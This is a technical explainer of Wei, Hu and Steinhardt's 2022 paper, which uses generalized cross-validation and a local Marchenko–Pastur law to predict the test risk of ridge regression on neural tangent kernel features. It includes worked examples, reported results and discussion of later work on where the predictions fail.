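# Random matrix predictions of how neural representations generalize (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022)

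## What did the paper try to predict, and why?

In machine learning, generalization is a model's ability to do well on data it was not trained on. The models of most interest today are neural networks, functions with very many adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of what they show. Engineers usually measure generalization by holding back some labelled examples as a test set and counting the model's mistakes on them. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) asked how well a theory could predict generalization from the training data alone, without a test set. Their predictions are for a simpler model built on top of a real image network, not the network itself, so what they tell us about the network depends on how well the simpler model approximates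 it.

The work starts from the puzzle of why large networks generalize at all. They often have many more parameters than training examples, so under conventional statistics one would expect them to memorize the examples and fail on everything else. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that large networks can fit even random labels perfectly. A network with a perfect training score may therefore do very well on new images or no better than chance, and a theory based only on how much a network *could* fit can't predict which.

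Many theorists have since studied noisy labels, trying to explain why fitting the noise does so little harm. Wei and colleagues think noise is mostly irrelevant, because the puzzling behaviour also appears in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong, and the best models classify over 99% of its test images correctly.

### Risk and ridge regression

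The setting is linear regression. A list of P numbers, the features, describes each input x, and the label y is a weighted sum of them, y = βᵀx. The weights β are the ground truth, which nobody knows. From N examples one computes an estimate β̂. The training error, or empirical risk, is the mean squared error of β̂ on those N examples. The generalization risk is its expected squared error on a new input from the same distribution:

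R(β̂) = E[(βᵀx − β̂ᵀx)²]

When P is larger than N, infinitely many choices of β̂ fit the training data exactly, and something has to pick one. Ridge regression does so with a penalty on large coefficients. It minimizes

(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − β̂ᵀxᵢ)² + λ‖β̂‖²

where λ is the ridge strength. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the smallest β̂ that fits as well as possible.

A made-up case has two features and one training example. The true weights are (1, 1), and the features are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 8 and 2. The example is x = (2, 1), so its label is 3. With λ close to zero, ridge regression gives β̂ = (1.2, 0.6), which has a training error of 0 and a generalization risk of 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.4² = 0.64. With λ = 1, the estimate becomes (1, 0.5), the training error rises to 0.25, and the risk falls to 0.5. Fitting the example less closely gave a better model, and the training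 error didn't match the risk in either case.

The numbers 8 and 2 are the eigenvalues of the population covariance E[xxᵀ] (strictly, the second moment matrix). Its eigenvectors are the directions along which the features vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the mean square along one direction. A mistake along a direction with a larger eigenvalue increases the prediction error more. The training set gives only a sample covariance, whose eigenvalues in the example are 5 and 0, far from 8 and 2. More data would help, but with millions of features and tens of thousands of images, the sample eigenvalues are still a poor approximation of the population ones.

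Wei and colleagues wanted to predict the generalization risk of ridge regression from the training examples and λ, without a test set. Calculating the 0.64 above required both the true weights and the population eigenvalues, and neither is known for real photographs. The paper therefore uses generalized cross-validation, a formula from 1978 that scales up the training error by a factor computed from the sample eigenvalues.

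Wei and colleagues assume that labels are an exact weighted sum of the features. They show that this loses little generality, because in high dimensions a noisy problem is indistinguishable from a noiseless one with a complicated ground truth. If the label is really βᵀx + ξ, where ξ is random noise, we can add a feature √t·ξ with true weight 1/√t. Their product is ξ, so the label is again an exact weighted sum. As t goes to zero, the extra feature becomes too small for ridge regression to use, and the fit converges to the one on the noisy data.

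### Why predict what one could measure

In the slides for their talk at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Wei and colleagues ask that a theory of generalization predict empirical phenomena accurately and explain precisely why they arise. They name two such phenomena. Error falls as a power law as the training set grows, and networks already trained on a large general image collection (pretraining) do better than networks that start from random parameters. Measuring error on a test set is easier than predicting it, so saving test data can't be the main reason for the predictions. But the slides say that "Test error has no explanatory power". Measuring it shows how well one model did on one dataset, but not why, or how the error would change if the training set were twice as large.

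Wei's doctoral dissertation, *Learning and Decision-Making in Complex Environments* (2023), which includes the paper as a chapter, also gives the motive as finding mathematical foundations for an accurate predictive theory of generalization in high-dimensional models. Such a theory should at least work for linear regression, since there is little reason to trust it on full networks if it gets linear models wrong. Wei and colleagues found that most existing approaches do get them wrong, and some even predict that error rises with more data. A theory that works for linear models still may not extend to networks that learn new features as they train.

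Researchers still have this ambition. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that theory plays little role in the daily practice of the field, and call for a theory that makes quantitative predictions that simple experiments can check. They count kernel regression, the method Wei and colleagues studied, among the solvable cases from which such a theory could develop.

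"Prediction" here means only computing the error of a given kind of model on a given kind of data. The paper contains no claim about AI timelines, and its stated aims are scientific. Readers may connect it with Steinhardt's separate interest in forecasting AI, which includes blog posts about the pace of benchmark progress and about abilities that emerge unexpectedly as models grow.

### Gradients as features

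Linear regression on raw pixels classifies images poorly, and predicting the error of a poor classifier would prove little. Wei and colleagues needed features rich enough for a linear model to perform almost as well as a modern network, so they used those of the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK).

Start with a network whose parameters have some fixed values θ₀. Feed in an image and pick one output, say the score for "cat". Then work out how much that score would change if one nudged the first parameter slightly, then the second, and so on through all of them. The results form the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, and this list becomes the image's feature vector. The choice has a justification in calculus. While the parameters θ stay close to θ₀,

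f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

so the output is linear in the parameter changes. Regression on gradients is roughly what training would amount to if the network never moved far from its starting point.

Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 for infinitely wide networks with random parameters, where the gradients provably stay fixed throughout training. An empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) is computed from an actual, finite network, where the gradients are not guaranteed to stay fixed. But the network can be pretrained, and Wei and colleagues report that the eNTKs they used classify better than the best infinite-width kernels.

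Wei, Hu and Steinhardt used residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, in four sizes from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 (the number is how many layers the network has). Some had random parameters. Others were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and given a random output layer for the new task. A ResNet-101 has 44 million parameters, so each image has 44 million features. For the 75,750 training images of Food-101, a dataset of 101 kinds of dish, the table of features would hold about 3.3 trillion numbers.

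Nobody has to write that table down, because ridge regression needs only the dot products between feature vectors. In the two-feature example with λ = 1, the prediction for a new input is its dot product with (2, 1), times 3, divided by 6. For the input (1, 3) that gives 5 × 3 / 6 = 2.5, the same as applying the weights (1, 0.5) directly. With N examples, one collects the dot products in an N × N matrix K, the kernel, and the prediction is

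k(x)ᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹y

where k(x) lists the dot products of the new input with the training inputs. This is kernel regression. For Food-101 the kernel is 75,750 by 75,750, or about 5.7 billion entries. That is still large, but Wei and colleagues diagonalized each kernel once and could then try many values of λ cheaply.

The number of classes causes another difficulty, because a network with 101 outputs has 101 gradients per image, and the complete kernel for Food-101 would have more than 7.6 million rows. Averaged over the random values of the output layer, however, the complete kernel consists of one N × N block repeated for every class, with zeros between different classes. Wei and colleagues therefore estimated that block from a single random output and used it for all the classes. The task then splits into one regression per class, with targets that mark whether an image belongs to that class.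 The generalization risk they report is the sum of the squared errors over the classes.

In *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2023) observed that most users of the eNTK had relied on shortcuts of this sort with little or no justification. They proved that a related shortcut, called "sum of logits", converges to the true eNTK at initialization. This supports the single-output version only indirectly, especially for pretrained networks. The shortcut does not undermine the predictions, because Wei and colleagues tested them on regression with the same kernel they had computed, but it does matter if the results are read as facts about the complete eNTK. Wei and colleagues also released a code library that can compute the kernel of a ResNet-101 on all of CIFAR-10.

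### How close the kernel comes to fine-tuning

People usually adapt a pretrained network to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train all its parameters on the new examples. Linear regression on the activations of the last layer, the network's final internal description of an image, takes less computation. Wei and colleagues compared both methods with kernel regression on the eNTK. The figures are test errors, the percentages of test images each method misclassified.

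| Dataset and pretrained network | Last-layer regression | eNTK regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

On every dataset, the eNTK closes between two thirds and five sixths of the gap between last-layer regression and fine-tuning, which is enough to make it a serious test bed. (Elsewhere in the paper, its CIFAR-100 error is 19.9%, for the fit with the lowest squared error, but this changes little.) Still, something happens in fine-tuning that the fixed gradients don't capture. The eNTK makes more than one and a half times as many mistakes as fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and its error rate on Food-101 is six percentage points higher.

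Similar accuracy also doesn't establish that the two methods work in the same way, as later research on language models showed. Prompted by the image results, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 text classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The eNTK reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the tasks. They then checked whether the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant during fine-tuning. Only 8 tasks consistently passed these checks, which used thresholds set by hand. On a news classification task, the kernel did well even though fine-tuning with Adam, a common training algorithm, did not follow the linear approximation.

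How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on the prompt, a phrase that turns the task into filling in a missing word, as in the model's original training. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one. On a question-sorting task whose prompt was only a colon, the kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3% with 16 examples per class. Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that the linear approximation holds when the pretrained model can nearly do the task already and has to change only a little.

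One can also force the change to be small. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters and proved a bound on how far the fine-tuned model can then drift from its linear approximation. Their experiments, mainly on RoBERTa-base with a method that trains a small set of added parameters, only partly support this. On a sentiment task, a strong penalty cut the distance between the two models' outputs from 2.79 to 1.71 and lowered accuracy by about two points, but weak penalties increased the distance. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when one fine-tunes sufficiently wide pretrained networks, including transformers, the design behind current language models. Experiments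 on a model of 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, can't establish how wide a network must be in practice.

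## How does training error yield a prediction of test error?

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the generalization risk without a test set. For each of the N training examples, it fits the model to the other N − 1 and records the squared error on the one left out. It then averages these errors. For ridge regression, all N errors can be computed from a single fit to all N examples.

Let fᵢ be the prediction for example i when the model trains on everything, and gᵢ the prediction when it trains on everything except example i. Now imagine changing the label yᵢ to gᵢ and fitting all N examples. We would get back the model that never saw example i, because it already has the lowest penalized error on the others and makes no error on the changed label. Ridge predictions are also linear in the labels. If yᵢ changes by some amount, the prediction for example i changes by hᵢ times that amount,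 where the leverage hᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the features and λ. So gᵢ = fᵢ + hᵢ(gᵢ − yᵢ), which rearranges to

yᵢ − gᵢ = (yᵢ − fᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

The leave-one-out error is the ordinary residual divided by one minus the leverage, provided the product Nλ stays fixed when the example is removed. In the earlier two-feature example with λ = 1, the single training example had a label of 3, a prediction of 2.5 and a leverage of 5/6. Dividing the residual of 0.5 by 1/6 gives 3, which equals the label because a model fitted to no examples predicts 0. Squaring this error gives a risk estimate of 9, but the true risk was 0.5, so one example is far too few for the method.

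Generalized cross-validation (GCV) replaces each leverage with the average leverage. Craven and Wahba introduced it in 1978, and Golub, Heath and Wahba applied it to choosing the ridge strength in 1979. Their reason was a symmetry. If one rotates the data, replacing the N examples and their labels with N suitable mixtures of them, ridge regression finds the same β̂ with the same training error. The individual leverages change, however, and the leave-one-out estimate changes with them. The average leverage stays the same. It equals the mean of λ̂ᵢ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ) over the N sample eigenvalues λ̂ᵢ, so one minus the average is the mean of λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ), and

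GCV = training error / [(1/N) Σ λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ)]²

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed from the training set. As λ goes to 0, the training error and the denominator both go to 0, but their ratio tends to N·yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)², where K is the kernel matrix and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. GCV therefore gives a definite prediction even for a model that fits its training data perfectly.

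Averaging the leverages looks risky when they are all close to 1, because the division then magnifies small differences between them. Wei and colleagues instead justify the formula with random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large matrices with random entries.

### Effective regularization and the random matrix law

Write C for the population covariance and Ĉ for the sample covariance. With unlimited data the two would be equal, and ridge regression would multiply the part of β along the i-th eigenvector by λᵢ/(λ + λᵢ). With only N examples it behaves as if the penalty were larger than λ. This larger penalty is the effective regularization κ, the positive solution of

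1 = λ/κ + (1/N) Σ λᵢ/(κ + λᵢ)

where the sum runs over all P population eigenvalues. Each term in the sum is close to 1 if λᵢ is much larger than κ and close to 0 if it is much smaller, so the sum roughly counts the directions that the model learns. When λ = 0 this count has to equal N. A model with N examples can learn about N directions, and κ marks the level below which eigenvalues are too small to be among them. The excess of κ over λ is at most the sum of the population eigenvalues divided by N, so it disappears as the data grow.

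The local Marchenko–Pastur law consists of two approximations:

(1/N) Σ 1/(λ̂ᵢ + λ) ≈ 1/κ

vᵀ λ(λI + Ĉ)⁻¹ v ≈ vᵀ κ(κI + C)⁻¹ v

The first approximation lets us compute κ from the training data, although its definition involves the unknown population eigenvalues. The second means that the sample covariance with penalty λ should act like the population covariance with penalty κ along any one direction v chosen without looking at the training examples. Neither approximation requires the sample eigenvalues to be close to the population ones. Marchenko and Pastur's original theorem of 1967 concerned the distribution of the eigenvalues as a whole. The result for single directions matters here because β is a single direction.

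Several groups of theorists had already used κ to approximate the generalization risk. Their formula is the omniscient risk estimate:

R_omni = (∂κ/∂λ) · κ² Σ λᵢ(βᵀvᵢ)² / (κ + λᵢ)²

where vᵢ is the i-th population eigenvector. The name fits because one would have to know both C and β to calculate it. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, point out that the formula is proportional to the risk of ridge regression on unlimited data with penalty κ. Such a model misses a fraction κ/(κ + λᵢ) of β along vᵢ, and the square of what it misses counts λᵢ times. The remaining factor, ∂κ/∂λ, is never below 1 and accounts for the extra error from having a random, finite sample.

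### From training error to the omniscient estimate

The argument of Wei and colleagues that GCV approximates this formula takes only a few lines if one treats the two approximations as equalities. When the labels have no noise, the ridge solution misses the truth by β − β̂ = λ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹β. The training error is the mean square of (β − β̂)ᵀx over the training examples, so

training error = λ² βᵀ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ Ĉ (Ĉ + λI)⁻¹β

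For an ordinary number s, the derivative of λ/(λ + s) with respect to λ is s/(λ + s)². The same rule works for the matrix Ĉ, which gives

training error = λ² · ∂/∂λ [βᵀ λ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ β]

The bracket is now the left side of the second approximation, with β as the vector v. GCV divides the training error by the square of the mean of λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ), and the factors of λ² cancel:

GCV = [(1/N) Σ 1/(λ + λ̂ᵢ)]⁻² · ∂/∂λ [βᵀ λ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ β]

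Next, swap the sample quantities for population ones. The first approximation turns the first factor into κ², and the second replaces the expression inside the derivative:

GCV ≈ κ² · ∂/∂λ [βᵀ κ(κI + C)⁻¹ β]

Since λ enters only through κ, the derivative is ∂κ/∂λ times the derivative with respect to κ, and the latter is Σ λᵢ(βᵀvᵢ)²/(κ + λᵢ)². Multiplying the factors together gives the omniscient risk estimate.

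The same calculation explains the gap between training and test performance. GCV divides the training error by the square of the mean of λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ), which is about λ/κ by the first approximation. The generalization risk is therefore about (κ/λ)² times the training error. If limited data triple the penalty, so that κ = 3λ, the risk is about nine times the training error.

The differentiation step needs justification because two functions can be close while their slopes differ, as when one of them has small, rapid ripples. Wei and colleagues rule this out in the full proof. The functions here are analytic (a power series represents them), so a polynomial of fairly low degree approximates their difference well. Such a polynomial can't be steep in the middle of an interval if it stays tiny over the whole interval.

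The proof also has to connect the omniscient estimate to the actual risk, which is

R(β̂) = λ² βᵀ(Ĉ + λI)⁻¹ C (Ĉ + λI)⁻¹β

This expression differs from the training error only in having C in the middle instead of Ĉ, but differentiating with respect to λ does not produce it. Instead, one changes the penalty matrix from λI to λ(I + tC) and differentiates with respect to t at t = 0. The rest of the derivation is similar, except that the random matrix law must hold for a family of rescaled versions of the data.

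### A case with a known answer

Suppose there are twice as many features as examples (P = 2N), N is large, the features are independent Gaussian variables with mean square 1, and the labels have no noise. Every population eigenvalue is 1, but the N nonzero sample eigenvalues range from about 0.17 to 5.83, so the sample covariance is a poor estimate of the population covariance.

Take λ = 2/3. The equation for κ becomes 1 = (2/3)/κ + 2/(κ + 1), and the solution is κ = 2. So κ/λ = 3 and GCV multiplies the training error by 9. To find the risk we also need ∂κ/∂λ. Differentiating the equation for κ gives

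∂κ/∂λ = 1 / [1 − (1/N) Σ λᵢ²/(κ + λᵢ)²]

which is 1/(1 − 2/9) = 9/7 here. The omniscient estimate is then 9/7 × 4 × 1/9 = 4/7 of ‖β‖², the squared length of β. The training error is a ninth of that, 4/63. For comparison, always predicting 0 has a risk equal to ‖β‖², so this model has removed 3/7 of the error, while its training error alone would suggest that it had removed nearly all of it.

With a stronger penalty of λ = 3/2, κ rises to 3, the multiplier falls to 4 and the risk rises to 9/14 of ‖β‖². As λ goes to 0, κ tends to 1 and ∂κ/∂λ to 2, so the predicted risk tends to 2 × 1 × 1/4 = 1/2 of ‖β‖². We can check this last figure without random matrix theory. At λ = 0, the fitted β̂ is the projection of β onto the space spanned by the N training examples. Those examples point in random directions, so they span a random half of the 2N dimensions. On average, the projection therefore keeps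 half the squared length of β, and the error is the other half.

### The theorem

Wei and colleagues scale the problem so that the mean squared label and the mean squared length of the feature vector are at most 1. Their theorem then applies whenever the local Marchenko–Pastur law holds for ridge strengths between λ/2 and 3λ/2 (and for the rescaled data mentioned above). With high probability,

|GCV − R(β̂)| ≲ N^(−1/2) · 1/λ

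where ≲ hides constants and factors that grow more slowly than any power of N. It makes no further assumption about how the features are distributed.

One reason earlier results were not suited to regression on network features is the size of β. The best previous bound on the error of the omniscient estimate, by Hastie and colleagues, grew with ‖β‖², and ‖β‖ seems to be very large for network features. The fitted β̂ at λ = 0 is a projection of β, so it can't be longer than β, yet its length keeps growing quickly as examples are added. The new bound depends instead on the mean squared label, which stays small however long β is.

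The theorem also allows the ratio P/N to vary widely. Many analyses assume that P and N grow together at a fixed ratio, but studying the effect of more data means keeping the network, and therefore P, fixed while N changes.

The last difference is the gap between training error and risk. The proofs from the 1970s assumed that the test inputs are the same as the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels. Without noise, the risk in that setting equals the training error. Golub, Heath and Wahba also needed the average leverage to go to zero, which forces κ/λ towards 1. Several modern analyses of ridge regression apply only when κ/λ is at most 2, where the risk is at most about four times the training error. The worked example, whose ratio is 3, falls outside that range, as do the best-performing models in the experiments.

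The theorem depends on the law it assumes. Knowles and Yin proved a version of that law in 2017 for features that are linear mixtures of independent random variables with bounded moments, provided that a fixed share of the population eigenvalues isn't too small compared with the largest. The gradients of an image network don't obviously meet these conditions. Wei and colleagues therefore treat the law as a hypothesis, which they expect to hold more broadly, and test some of its consequences on real features.

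### Noise as one more feature

The theorem also covers noisy labels without a separate analysis, by treating the noise as the extra feature √t·ξ described earlier, with true weight 1/√t. If the noise has variance σ², this feature has eigenvalue tσ², which vanishes as t shrinks to zero and leaves κ unchanged. The feature's squared weight is 1/t, so its term in the omniscient sum tends to σ²/κ², and the risk estimate rises by (∂κ/∂λ)σ². This is the known formula for the effect of noise, including the noise in the new labels. Because the extra weight grows without limit, the argument works only with a bound that doesn't depend on the size of β, as is the case here.

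In the worked example, noise adds (9/7)σ² to the risk at λ = 2/3 and 2σ² as λ goes to 0. The stronger penalty, which had the higher risk without noise, therefore has the lower risk once σ² exceeds a tenth of ‖β‖².

Wei and colleagues proved that the law still holds under this construction when the noise averages to zero for every input, with an added error of order N^(−1/2). When ξ is a systematic part of the label that no linear function of the features can capture, they can bound the added error only by a multiple of σ/λ, which does not shrink with more data.

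### The gap at small λ

In their experiments, Wei and colleagues set λ = λ₀/N, with the same set of λ₀ values for every N. This is a natural choice because the penalty from limited data also shrinks as N grows. But substituting it into the theorem gives a bound of order √N/λ₀, which increases with the amount of data. Always predicting 0 has a risk of at most 1 on this scale, so a bound above 1 is useless. With λ₀ = 1 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound is about 224, ignoring the hidden factors.

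The part of the proof that bounds the difference between GCV and the omniscient estimate still holds. The bound is of order N^(−1/2) · (1 + (Nλ)^(−3/2)), where Nλ is the constant λ₀, and it comes to about 0.009 in the CIFAR-10 case. The step from the omniscient estimate to the true risk fails. Knowles and Yin's proof of the law also requires λ to be bounded away from zero. Wei and colleagues list both difficulties as open problems.

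Two years later, Misiakiewicz and Saeed closed much of this gap for some kinds of features. They don't divide the sum of squared errors by N, so their ridge strength is N times the one used here, and λ₀/N becomes λ₀. For "concentrated" features, they proved that the ratio of GCV to the true risk differs from 1 by order N^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, as long as λ₀ stays above a fixed positive value. Because this bound is relative, it is still informative when the risk is shrinking towards zero. It also holds for a range of penalties at once, so choosing the penalty with the lowest GCV gives close to the lowest possible risk. The bound deteriorates rapidly for small λ₀, although they did not try to optimize that part of the proof.

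A feature vector x is concentrated if, for every fixed positive semidefinite matrix A, xᵀAx stays close to its average across inputs. Gaussian features are concentrated, but many nonlinear kernels have features with heavier tails. Misiakiewicz and Saeed handle some of these kernels by splitting the features into two groups. The leading directions must be reasonably well behaved, and the many weak directions must together act like a constant added to the ridge strength. They verified both conditions for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend only on the dot product of two inputs. In that setting, the relative error is at most of order d^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, so the guarantee improves slowly with dimension.

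The split also gives a guarantee at λ = 0 if the small eigenvalues have enough total weight, spread over many more than N directions, because they then act as a ridge penalty. Otherwise, the guarantee requires a positive λ.

*Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices* (Stark and Dörnemann, 2026) relaxes a different assumption. Its error bounds for GCV require only bounded fourth moments, so the underlying random variables can have much heavier tails. But its results require P/N to stay bounded and λ to stay at least a fixed distance from zero, which excludes λ = λ₀/N as N grows. They also assume that the features are linear mixtures of independent variables.

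Neither pair of researchers showed that the gradients of a pretrained network meet their conditions. But Misiakiewicz and Saeed found that the omniscient formula closely matched the error of three standard kernels on images of handwritten digits, with λ = 0 and eigenvalues estimated from 25,000 images. They offer this as an illustration, since they had not shown that the digits satisfy their assumptions. They also note that it is easy to construct kernels whose test error does not settle near a predictable value at any sample size.

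## How accurate were the predictions, and when should they fail?

Wei and colleagues tested GCV on five network-dataset pairs. Four of the networks were pretrained, and the fifth was a ResNet-18 with random parameters, applied to Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of clothing. For each pair, they fitted ridge regression on the eNTK with training sets of many sizes. At each size, they varied the ridge strength over a range wide enough that extending it in either direction barely changed the risk. They compared GCV's prediction for each fit with the actual generalization risk.

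When the targets are shifted to average zero and the squared errors are summed over the classes, always predicting zero gives a risk of at most 1 (0.9 with ten equally common classes).

Over 90% of the predictions had both an absolute and a relative error of at most 0.09. The relative limit is stricter when the risk is below 1. For a risk of 0.3, it requires a prediction between about 0.27 and 0.33. Most predictions were nearly perfect when Nλ was large and slightly off when it was small, which fits the theory, because its error bounds also loosen as Nλ shrinks. At a fixed Nλ, the predictions tended to improve with more data. They were also accurate at the ridge strengths with the lowest risk, where the training error was far below the risk.

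### Two rival measures

Wei and colleagues compared GCV with two older kinds of estimate. The norm-based estimate is ‖β̂‖/√N, the length of the fitted coefficient vector divided by the square root of the number of examples. Under many classical guarantees, the risk is small when this quantity is small. The spectrum-only estimate uses the sample eigenvalues and assumes a random ground truth with no preferred direction. Its two free parameters are the signal strength and the noise level. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the actual risk over all combinations of N and λ.

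| Dataset and network | GCV | Spectrum-only | Norm-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 (random) | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

On every dataset, the norm-based measure tends to be higher for better models, when it should be lower. At λ = 0, β̂ is a projection of β onto a space that each new example enlarges, so the length of β̂ can only grow. In the earlier Gaussian example, it grows exactly as fast as √N, so the measure stays constant while the risk falls. On the network features, it grows faster than √N, so the measure rises while the risk falls. Varying λ also causes problems, because a very large penalty shrinks β̂ almost to zero and gives the best possible score to a model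 that has learned nothing.

Wei and colleagues chose the spectrum-only estimate's two parameters to match the actual risks as closely as possible, an advantage no real predictor could have. The estimate was still less accurate than GCV on every dataset, and it was nearly useless on Fashion-MNIST. GCV uses the labels through the training error, whereas this estimate summarizes them in two numbers.

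Correlation is a weak test, though, because it ignores any constant offset or scale. An estimate could be far too high everywhere and still score 1. The spectrum-only estimate has a correlation of 0.977 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as GCV's 0.979 on Food-101. The better evidence for GCV is that its predictions were close to the actual risk without any fitting.

### Checking the random matrix law

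Accurate predictions don't prove that GCV works for the reason the theory gives. Checking the local Marchenko–Pastur law directly would require the population covariance and the ground truth, which nobody knows for real photographs.

Wei and colleagues instead tested a consequence of the law. Consider the quantity

yᵀ(K + NλI)⁻¹y

which one can compute from the training labels and the kernel. If the law holds, it is approximately Σ λᵢ(βᵀvᵢ)²/(κ + λᵢ), where N and λ appear only through the effective regularization κ. Two training sets of different sizes should then give the same value whenever their ridge strengths produce the same κ. In the Gaussian example, λ = 2/3 gave κ = 2. With twice as many examples, it takes λ = 4/3 to get κ = 2 again, and the quantity should be a third of ‖β‖² both times.

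For the real features, Wei and colleagues estimated κ from the sample eigenvalues and plotted a rescaled version of the quantity against κ. The curves for different N nearly coincided across a range of networks and datasets. This is good evidence that the two parts of the law are consistent with each other, but it tests only the direction of the ground truth. The full theorem also requires the law to hold for rescaled versions of the data, which this check doesn't test.

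### What GCV does not predict

GCV estimates squared error, but people usually judge an image classifier by the percentage of images it gets wrong. A model can misclassify an image and still have a lower squared error than a model that classifies it correctly. Suppose one model gives the correct class a score of 0.2 and every other class 0. It classifies the image correctly, with a squared error of 0.64. Another model gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55. It misclassifies the image, but its squared error is about 0.61. Wei and colleagues leave predicting classification accuracy to future work.

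They also leave open what happens when the test data come from a different distribution. In the two-feature example near the start, the fit with λ close to zero had a risk of 0.64. If the mean squares of the two features, 8 and 2, were swapped in the test data, the risk would rise to 2 × 0.2² + 8 × 0.4² = 1.36, but GCV would stay the same because it depends only on the training set.

*Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) showed that, for Gaussian data, the training error is proportional to the generalization risk only if the test data have the same covariance as the training data and any label noise is correlated across examples in the same way as the inputs. Otherwise, no factor computed from the eigenvalues can convert the training error into the generalization risk.

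### Correlated examples

GCV also assumes that the training examples are independent. Frames from one video, or measurements taken on consecutive days, are not.

In the extreme case where every training example is entered twice, GCV underestimates the risk. In the Gaussian example with λ = 2/3, GCV correctly predicted a risk of 4/7 of ‖β‖². Duplicating the data doesn't change the fitted model, its training error or its true risk, because the duplicates add no information. But half of the sample eigenvalues are now zero, so the average in GCV's denominator rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and the multiplier falls from 9 to 9/4. GCV now predicts 1/7 of ‖β‖², a quarter of the true risk. Leave-one-out cross-validation also fails here, because the copy of the omitted example stays in the training set.

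Atanasov and colleagues studied milder correlations, which fade as two examples get further apart in time. Their corrected formula, CorrGCV, agreed with GCV when the correlations were very short-lived. When the correlations lasted for about 100 time steps, CorrGCV matched the actual risk, while GCV and earlier attempts to repair it were wrong, some too high and others too low. CorrGCV needs an estimate of how the examples are correlated, and it works only if the label noise has the same correlations. In a simulation with strongly correlated inputs and independent noise, CorrGCV failed too.

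### Feature vectors of unequal length

The random matrix law also needs some independence among the features. As an extreme example, Wei and colleagues note that the convergence they need would fail if every feature were a copy of a single random variable z, because the data would have P features but only one dimension. This could happen even if the features were linear mixtures of independent variables, since the mixture could copy just one of them into every feature. The proof by Knowles and Yin therefore also restricts how many of the population eigenvalues can be close to zero.

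In this example, the squared length of an input is Pz², which varies as much as z² does, however large P is. With many independent features of similar size, by contrast, the variations average out and all inputs have nearly the same length. GCV is still fairly accurate on the copied features. If z has mean square 1 and the labels have no noise, the ratio of GCV to the true risk is close to the average of z² over the training set. For a Gaussian z, GCV's typical error is about 14% with 100 examples and less than 1% with 50,000.

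Unequal lengths distort GCV more when the data really have many dimensions. In the Gaussian example with λ close to zero, doubling all the features of a random half of the inputs, in both training and test data, also doubles their labels. The fitted weights don't change, because an exact fit to a doubled example puts the same condition on them as an exact fit to the original. The squared errors on half of the test inputs become four times as large, so the true risk rises by a factor of 2.5, from 0.5 to 1.25 times ‖β‖². GCV rises by a factor of only 1.6, to 0.8 times ‖β‖², which is 64% of the true risk.

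The leave-one-out estimate is still right in this case because it uses each example's own leverage. GCV uses the average leverage instead, which works only if the leverages are similar. *ROTI-GCV* (2024) treats a wider class of data, including the example above, in which rotating the features leaves the distribution of the training matrix unchanged. GCV is generally biased for this class, and the paper offers a corrected formula.

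The diagonal of the kernel matrix contains the squared length of every feature vector, so one can check whether the lengths are unequal in a real network. GCV was accurate in the experiments, which suggests that the lengths did not vary enough there to make its predictions much worse.

### Stopping early

Engineers train neural networks with gradient descent rather than ridge regression. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters in many small steps that reduce the training error, and engineers often stop it before the fit is perfect. Stopping early limits the coefficients much as a ridge penalty does, so GCV might work here too. For a linear model, the predictions after any number of steps are still linear in the labels, so one can compute the average leverage and apply the formula.

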